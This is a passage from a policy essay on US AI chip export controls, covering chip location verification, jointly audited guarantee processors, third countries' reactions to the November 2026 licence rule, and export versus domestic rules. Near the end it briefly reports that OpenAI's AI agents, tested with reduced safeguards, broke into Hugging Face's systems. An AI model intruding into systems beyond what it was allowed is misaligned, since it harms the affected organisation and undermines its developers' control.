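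Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, the day the suspension of the affiliates rule also ends. If American negotiators used those deadlines to offer chipmaking equipment in return for limits on large training runs, China's answer would be better evidence about the controls than any meeting so far.

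## Whether export-control technology could verify an agreement

If Washington offered China chipmaking equipment in return for limits on large training runs, each government would want to check that the other was complying. Some tools for checking exist because American officials, companies and researchers wanted to stop chips from reaching China. Designs, prototypes and feasibility reviews can show how much of that work a treaty could reuse, but not whether either government would agree to it.

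### What a treaty would need

Officials who enforce an export control need to find out whether a chip has reached a forbidden country or company, but they do not have to open their own country's data centres to anyone. Under an agreement to limit training runs, each government would need to know how many chips the other had, where they were and what they were computing. Neither would want to reveal its commercial or military secrets.

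| Tool | Existing or proposed use in export control | What a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | A record of who owns each exported chip | Entries for chips in both countries, in a record that neither government could alter alone |
| **Sales records** | Exporters' certificates and customs data, which can reveal resale through other countries | Declarations of the chips each country already has, which the other's inspectors could check |
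| **Location checks** | Evidence that a chip has not gone to China | Checks in both countries, precise enough to match a chip to a declared building |
| **Customer checks** | The identity and ownership of foreign buyers and cloud customers | The same duties for domestic customers, with protection for their data and code |
| **Supply-chain monitoring** | Limits on who may buy chipmaking machines | Inspectors in American, Chinese and Taiwanese factories, with protection for manufacturing secrets |

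In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reuse most of these tools in a plan for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". They would combine registries and customer checks with production limits and chips that stop at a set number of operations. They compare the system to taxation, in which employers withhold tax in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. They do not assume that the technology is mature or that the political will exists, but reusing these tools would mean that governments did not have to start from nothing.

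### How a location check works

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, which proves which chip answered. The server measures how long this took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so after a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

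*d* = 200 × *t*/2 km.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Malaysia. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, which rules out mainland China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Slow equipment and indirect cable routes can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

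Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could use security features already in Nvidia's H100. It also reveals little about the customer. Burga notes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that it shows only the broad area where a chip is and nothing about what the chip is doing.

Nvidia has already built software to verify where its GPUs are. The software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delay and server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It gave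 no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a declared data centre from a warehouse across town, so a treaty would also need inspectors or cameras. Precise checks also need servers close to the chips, so the United States would want servers it trusted inside China, and China would want the same in America. Each government would learn roughly where the other's data centres were, which would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

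### A processor both governments could audit

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to check a chip's work without revealing that work. In *Part III* of a series for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival countries could use them. A guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, keep a signed record of what the chip had done and block work that broke an agreed rule. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or disable the chip.

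Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the other's consent. A run of that size on 33,000 chips would use only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP per chip, so the guarantee processors would add up the operations across the whole cluster. They would stop the run at the limit unless both governments had signed an approval. Inspectors could confirm the total without seeing the model or its training data.

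Both governments would have to believe that the guarantee processor did only what its published design said. They could adapt a commercial security chip, but Aarne and Petrie expect most of these to be too weak, because chipmakers rush their products to market and design them to resist less determined attackers. An open-source design would be easier to examine, but one side might still fear a hidden weakness. People have long speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Engineers from both countries could reduce this fear by designing the device together and justifying each choice to one another.

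If the United States and China could not work together, each could supply a guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock if their results differed. A secret flaw in the American processor would then be of little use as long as the Chinese one worked properly. Aarne and Petrie think an increase in overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent would not make the idea unworkable.

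This arrangement guards against a processor that secretly permits too much, but not against one that blocks too much. If the device locks whenever the processors disagree, either country could stop the other's chips. China might prefer this to an off-switch that only the United States controlled, but it would still be letting the United States disable its chips.

The factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc on site and detailed tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If *n* devices in a large batch have been compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

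1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If inspectors randomly test one device in every 1,000, their chance of picking at least one compromised device is 63 per cent when 1,000 are compromised and 99 per cent when 5,000 are, but only 0.1 per cent when there is just one. Assuming the tests recognise a compromised device, sampling would be a good defence against cheating on a large training run, which takes thousands of chips. It would do much less to protect a finished model from theft, which might take only one compromised device.

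### What is ready and what is not

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level of readiness because a simple version is ready before a secure one. According to the review, no one has manufactured a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Deployable now** | Cloud providers' records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, on-site inspection |
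| **Near-term** | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| **Needs research** | Secure counters of operations, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, flexHEGs, off-switches |
| **Speculative** | Joint approval of training runs by several parties using cryptographic keys |

The table has most of the tools that suit export control in its upper half and most of those that would add something new to a treaty in its lower half. The agreement in the flexHEG example would need a device that nobody has built and joint approval, which Ansari rates as speculative.

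The main exception is on-site inspection, which is ready to use and well suited to a treaty. But it needs many inspectors, and they cannot watch every chip all the time.

The slower mechanisms may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that controls on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began now, the controls would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for governments to require them until sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

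These ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Ansari also argues that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records that reveal tampering, and a similar standard for chips would be easier to meet.

### Finding the chips that nobody declares

Verification devices don't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides the problem into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals concentrate on the first task. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could manage it, since they could cut a data centre's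 power as a last resort, and could also track new chips while so few factories make them. They consider only technical feasibility, not whether countries would consent.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 35 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 11 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about a month for one of 10²⁵ FLOP. If an agreement set the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have some time to find a hidden site of that size, but with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the run could be over before they started looking. As better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, governments would have to lower the limit and find smaller sites.

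Commercial records would narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It has located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it covered just the largest sites.

The export controls have made an agreement harder to verify because they give Chinese companies that bought smuggled chips a reason to hide them. Companies that bought chips openly have no particular reason to do so. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough to fill 66 data centres of the size at which detection by satellite starts to become unreliable. To declare these chips under a treaty, China would have to admit that it had them. The United States could make this easier by promising not to punish the owners or confiscate the chips, but supporters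 of the embargo would probably object to rewarding smugglers.

### Trading access for safeguards

One way to turn the embargo into an agreement is to offer chips to any country that accepts inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes this as a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would check whether each country had adequate rules for frontier training runs, such as risk assessments and audits of data centres. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Because chips soon become outdated, a country that broke the rules would fall behind even if it kept the ones it had.

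Belfield would build the system in four phases. The first would create a registry, which could start with reports from just five American companies and TSMC. The second would add random audits and a record of who was responsible for each chip at every stage. In the third, manufacturers would add location checks and other security features to the chips. In the last phase, the chipmaking countries would begin withholding chips from states that stayed out.

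Belfield's proposal would change the purpose of the controls, bringing it much closer to the safety rationale. A Chinese company cannot change where it is headquartered, but under the proposal China could gain access by changing how it regulates AI. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, and that excluded countries might resent it as they have resented the nuclear treaty. He answers the objection that it would antagonise China by saying that the existing controls offer China no such path to access.

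The penalties would be lopsided, however. The United States and its allies could punish a Chinese violation by ending chip sales, but punishing an American one would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to cut off their most important ally. The same paper proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together and rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. Chinese officials could reasonably see the package as a way to inspect China while the allies pulled ahead. Access to chips has also become a less attractive reward, now that Beijing is blocking even the H200s that Washington allows.

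Burga, of the Institute for Progress, proposes a more modest measure that BIS could adopt on its own. A company in a less trusted country, such as Malaysia or India, could import up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop those features. BIS did something similar in 2016, when it exempted well-encrypted data from some export rules, and the large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet the standard.

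Burga wrote the proposal for the worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, but BIS could attach the same kind of condition to other rules. The condition would not apply to China or Russia, because Burga thinks a determined government could get around the security features. Conditional exports could therefore pay for developing verification technology and allow it to be tested in practice, but only in countries outside the rivalry.

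### The H20 dispute

The Chinese government has already objected to the possibility of American controls inside chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways to access or control a device). The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

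Nvidia denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. He distinguished controls built into hardware from optional software that the customer manages.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and its security concern may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But American legislators had supplied that pretext by proposing to track the chips, and Nvidia has since made the concern more plausible. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips. Less than a year later, the company told foreign neoclouds that they would have to use the tool.

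### The Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal that worried Beijing is now close to becoming law. Under the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, exporters would have 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip (PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*).

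The version under discussion in November let the government choose between inspecting data centres, accepting companies' own statements and requiring each chip to signal its location when it comes online. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. His account is second-hand, but Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least a simple form of tracking is practical.

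On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one supporters needed, although Congress has not yet passed the bill. The same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

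Supporters of the Chip Security Act give reasons for tracking that would do little to reassure China. A statement in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release presents the act as a way to deny adversaries computing power. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that "America's AI advantage depends on controlling our chips". The act also raises the possibility of more flexible controls and larger shipments, but to "international partners" (ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025)).

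Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. If the US government could refuse to renew the licence, it would have something very close to the remote shutdown that Chinese regulators asked about in 2025.

A shared device is still possible. China's complaint was about secret control by a foreign government, and a jointly designed flexHEG would be neither secret nor under one government's control. But if Chinese officials first encounter verification hardware as part of an American embargo, engineers will have a harder time persuading them that a later version is different.

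### Chips made in China

Even if Beijing trusted American tracking, a treaty would need to cover chips that the tracking would miss. The Chip Security Act applies to exports, so it would mostly track American chips in third countries. It would not cover the much larger stock in the United States or the chips China makes for itself, including Huawei's, which supply a growing share of China's new compute.

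Huawei could add guarantee processors to its own chips. In the two-processor version of the flexHEG, one processor could be Chinese and the other American, and both countries' chips could use the same pair. But Huawei and its manufacturer would have to admit inspectors from the United States, which has spent years restricting their access to equipment and memory. Chips already in use would still need another form of monitoring.

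Inspectors can also take measurements outside the chips, recording how much power a data centre draws and how much data moves between its machines. This works much the same way whether the chips come from Nvidia or Huawei, and neither the United States nor China has to install the other's hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these methods could cover every case.

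The evidence so far comes from cooperative settings. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. No one has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work, and no published study reports how often power monitoring alone would raise a false alarm. The two governments could begin to fill those gaps with a trial at one declared data centre in each country, well before agreeing on a limit or putting a new device in any chip.

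## How third countries judge the controls

Most ways of controlling compute depend on third countries, meaning every state other than the United States and China, though a verification trial at two data centres would need only those two countries' consent. The main evidence of whether third countries accept the controls is what their governments say and do. Their actions are usually more informative than their statements, because governments that need American chips have reason to sound agreeable.

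### Why their consent matters

Dutch and Japanese companies make chipmaking machines that China can't yet replace. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions on this equipment in 2023, after American pressure. China's chip industry would benefit if either country dropped its restrictions.

The United States also needs help from countries that host data centres, because its agents cannot search a building in Jakarta on their own authority. After the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought, Indonesian officials raided the company's local subsidiary. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the officials found unused server racks with no GPUs, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

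Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked records of who was buying the chips. He asked Washington for the importers' names (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). Malaysian customs officers can stop shipments to China only if they know which ones to look for.

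Third countries can buy from either the United States or China, and any wider agreement would need their participation. If those two limited large training runs, a developer could evade the limit by moving to a country that had not signed.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the Biden administration tried to decide in advance how much compute each country could import.

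| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured** | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No national cap, if buyers promise not to pass the chips on without permission |
| **Middle** | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Malaysia, Poland and Singapore | Officials presume approval up to a national cap, then refuse |
| **Restricted** | China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Officials presume denial |

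The cap for a middle country was 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap allowed

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

of that speed. A country that devoted all of them to one training run, at 35 per cent of peak speed, would have needed about 11 months to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4. Governments could get up to double the allowance by giving Washington security assurances. Small buyers had an exemption for up to about 1,700 H100s a year each.

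Companies building large data centres could apply for approved status if they met BIS's security standards. An approved American company had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the basic cap allowed the whole country to import.

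The framework split the European Union's single market, putting ten member states in the favoured group and 17 in the middle one. A German data centre that had imported chips under the exemption for allies would have needed BIS's permission before letting a Polish company use them to train a closed model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission objected on the day of publication, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Among the companies that stood to lose business, Nvidia condemned the framework and Microsoft warned that the caps would push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

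On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The Commerce Department said the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration turned instead to deals with individual governments, and the same week it announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

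### Five countries and the risk of diversion

Eighteen months later, in November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for five of the former middle countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

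There is good evidence of diversion through parts of Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped, so Taiwanese servers that pass through another country appear only in China's figure. Some of these are ordinary servers that no control covers, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests many contained AI chips.

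The public case against Brazil is much weaker. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion there. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, connects the restriction to Brazil's plans to sell computing power abroad and gives the example of a data centre in Ceará state for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Those plans would explain American concern about remote access, but they do not show that anyone has smuggled chips out of Brazil.

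None of the five governments openly defied the rule in its first weeks. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would examine data centres more closely. Brazil's government said little, but it was assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

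Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government would address US AI chip export controls by agreeing a common position across government, strengthening enforcement, and holding talks with Washington. She also urged data-centre operators to learn what their customers were using the compute for, as well as who they were (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). Asking about use goes beyond a know-your-customer check and would bring Indonesia closer to an activity-based control.

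Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government had approved 117 data-centre projects but was waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially before notifying operators (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

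Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he would accept an American condition that chips produced in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The November rule's licence requirement concerns chips going into Malaysia, so Anwar seems to have been describing a separate demand in his negotiations with Washington. He did not expect a problem because, he said, "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries. That remark does not show whether he thought the terms were fair.

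Companies went further than the rule required. Officials will consider licences case by case, but by 26 November Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was not letting them ship servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. It is unclear how many projects have stopped or whether the halt is temporary.

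### How unevenly countries share compute

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Their combined share is about 82 per cent by Epoch AI's count of AI compute since 2022. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were sold in that period.

| | Share of AI compute | H100-equivalents | Per 1,000 people |
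|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 72% | 14.4 million | 42 |
| **China** | 10% | 2 million | 1.4 |
| **All other countries** | 18% | 3.6 million | 0.55 |

The average American has about 75 times as much AI compute as the average person outside the two countries. This ratio understates the inequality, because much of the remaining 18 per cent is in rich countries such as Japan and the Gulf states. The figures also count compute by where it is located rather than who controls it, so a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if an American cloud company owns it and a customer in Singapore is using it.

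Economic differences, rather than export controls, explain most of this gap. American companies could afford more chips, and many poorer countries lack the money and reliable electricity for large data centres. The 50,000-chip cap would have made little difference to a government that could not pay for 5,000. But the controls add a political obstacle, because a country that finds the money may still need the US government's permission.

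### Three grounds of legitimacy

A control can be lawful in the United States and still lack legitimacy abroad. Here, a control is legitimate if those it restricts have good reason to accept it even when it puts them at a disadvantage. They might accept it because they receive a fair share of the benefits, because officials followed a fair process, or because the reason for the control applies to everyone.

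#### A fair process

A fair process would let affected governments see the evidence, respond before the decision and challenge it afterwards. Like the November rule, the Diffusion Framework took effect before the public could comment, but it gave companies four months to prepare. American officials could reply that a warning in November would have given smugglers time to move their chips. This is a good reason for acting quickly, but it doesn't explain the lack of published evidence about Brazil.

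Neither the safety rationale nor the national-security rationale guarantees a fair process. An official who feared an imminent catastrophe might be even less willing to wait for comments. However, the safety rationale gives officials more reason to share their evidence with every government, since each could help prevent the harm. Officials acting on the national-security rationale often rely on intelligence they do not want to reveal.

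#### A fair share of the benefits

The November rule also does badly on this ground. Queiroz points out that a Brazilian company building a data centre in Brazil may need a licence for chips that an American competitor could import by filing only monthly reports. Brazil's government also plans to spend about R$1 billion on a public supercomputer, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign computing, and may need American permission to buy the chips for it.

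The national-security rationale justifies sharing compute with countries that help the United States keep its lead. Those countries may benefit, but their share depends on how useful they are to Washington and can shrink when American policy changes. The safety rationale is not necessarily fairer, because a freeze on the size of training runs would let countries with frontier developers keep what they had already built. A safety agreement would need to give other countries something in return, such as guaranteed access to tested models or compute for medicine and weather forecasting.

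#### A reason that applies to everyone

Chips can be diverted from any country, and Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of re-exported chips is the United States itself. A rule based purely on the risk of diversion would have to address that, and would not exempt a buyer in Malaysia only because its parent company is American.

The more basic aim of keeping the United States ahead gives Brazilians and Indonesians little reason to accept restrictions. In July 2026, an Indonesian deputy minister complained that other countries were weaponising technology chokepoints (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

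The national-security rationale appeals more to countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan. But nearly every government has promised by treaty not to spread nuclear weapons, so the goal of keeping AI from helping others build them would appeal to almost all of them.

Safety is the most persuasive reason for the controls in the eyes of third countries. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, Indonesians would be in danger whether the developer was in Beijing or San Francisco. But the argument persuades only if the country making it accepts the same limits. If an American official asked Indonesia to restrict training runs for the sake of humanity while exempting American companies, the rule would leave out developers whose models could cause the same harm.

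### What Washington and Beijing offer

The United States both offers its AI technology to third countries and restricts their access to it. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department promotes "full-stack" export packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications from American companies. On 1 December 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said he looked forward to exporting this stack securely to Singapore, Indonesia and others in the region, but he said only trusted partners would keep their access (Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026)). Nvidia's shipments to those countries had stopped days earlier.

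China's offer is mostly political. In July 2025 it published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai. They included Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

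China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses over five years. Courses do not replace chips, and China has few chips to spare, but Chinese companies can offer capable models for anyone to download, which cost less to share. Beijing's appeal to openness has also been weaker since October, when it proposed its own controls on exporting AI technology.

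Many governments would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (Aqil, 2026) describes Southeast Asia as caught between WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Indonesia joined WAICO as a founding member while insisting that it would work with both powers, according to *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (Indra and Tasyarani, 2026). In the same week, its economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, invited Huawei and ByteDance to expand their cooperation with Indonesia, according to *Indonesia invites Huawei, ByteDance to boost AI cooperation* (Antara News, 2026).

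Analysts warned at the time that Indonesia could lose access to American models and technology by joining the Chinese-led WAICO (Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*). Four months later, Indonesia and Brazil, another WAICO founder, were both on Washington's list of five. Singapore was also on the list, even though it had sided with Washington by signing the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, so WAICO membership can't explain the whole list.

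The United Nations process is the fairest of the three because it gives smaller countries a more equal voice, but it has the least power over compute. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Neither body can allocate chips or order a company to stop a training run.

Some governments are trying to build or buy their own compute. India had assembled a subsidised pool of about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, said Africa must not be left behind and have to catch up again, and African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund. Such projects can give researchers and companies more reliable access to compute, but still depend mostly on foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can realistically control how they run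 AI models and handle data, but cannot keep pace with the leaders in training frontier models. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, share computing facilities with their neighbours and keep downloadable models as a backup.

### Hoarding and the spread of risk

To critics in poorer countries, American controls can look like hoarding, with the country that has the most compute using safety or security as an excuse to keep it. Defenders reply that spreading compute adds risk, because each additional country able to train frontier models is another place where a developer might skip safety tests or thieves might steal a model, and another government whose consent a treaty would need.

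The reply is persuasive for very large clusters but much less so for most national projects. Suppose Brazil's supercomputer had 5,000 chips as fast as the H100. In 100 days, at 35 per cent of peak speed, it could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the American threshold for frontier models. A run below the threshold might still produce a dangerous specialised model, but officials could screen for that without restricting the whole country. Refusing the chips would also do little to stop people in Brazil from running a dangerous model that a foreign company had already published.

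Keeping compute scarce can also create risks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, and that a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, criminals can attack hospitals and banks in countries that have little AI of their own for defence. Those countries would be safer with dependable access to good models. Some of them lost that access when the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

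Concentrating compute does not guarantee that it will be used carefully. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 came from OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced developers, which had tested them with reduced safeguards. Hafid's request that Indonesian operators learn what their customers are computing could be a first step towards basing access on how customers use compute instead of on their nationality, if Indonesia and the United States could agree on which uses are dangerous and who would check.

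## Controls abroad compared with rules at home

No federal law requires American data centres to learn what their customers are computing, a step Hafid urged Indonesian operators to take. But a Chinese company that buys American chips has to account for who will use them and sometimes for who will receive the resulting models. Critics see this difference as evidence that Washington controls compute to beat China rather than to prevent a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on how large the difference is and what else might explain it.

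### The same cluster in Shanghai and in Texas

The United States has cleared some Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Running at 35 per cent of peak speed, that many H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 45 days. The table compares the American rules for a cluster of this size in a Shanghai data centre with those for the same cluster in an American company's data centre in Texas.

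| | Exported to Shanghai | Installed in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | A licence, which officials consider case by case | None |
| **Supply** | No delay to American orders, and total shipments to China of no more than half of those to US customers | No limit |
| **Independent testing** | An American laboratory checks the chips' speed and memory | None |
| **Customer checks** | The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must describe how | Sanctions law rules out some customers, but the owner has no general duty to identify the rest |
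| **Remote access** | The exporter must list users from China, Russia and six other places | No export licence, even if the user is a Chinese company |
| **Finished models** | If the buyer rents out the chips, weights may go only to parties that the application names or BIS approves | The developer may publish them |
| **Tariff** | 25 per cent as the chips pass through the United States | None on this ground |
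| **Model safety** | No requirement | Voluntary federal tests, and state duties for frontier developers |

The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale, and it may test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the laboratory confirms specifications such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. Its certificate shows that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

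To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must also ship from the United States, because officials still presume that they will deny licences for chips sent directly from Taiwan to China. Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Baker McKenzie (2026) concludes that the easier licensing appears to be tied to this tariff, through which the government collects the share of H200 revenue that Trump announced in December 2025.

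In Texas, federal regulators are more concerned with the cluster's demand for electricity. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid to file standards for data centres, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The Institute for Progress' *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes faster grid connections for data centres that meet security standards. This would give the federal government some of the leverage at home that licences give it abroad. However, most of Texas has its own grid, and the commission does not regulate connections to it.

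### The end of federal reporting

The gap was narrower under President Biden. His 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and required companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, including its location and total computing power. The example cluster has a peak of about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision, so its owner would have had to report it before training anything. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, most of the order concerned the government's own agencies. These reports were one of its few direct demands on companies.

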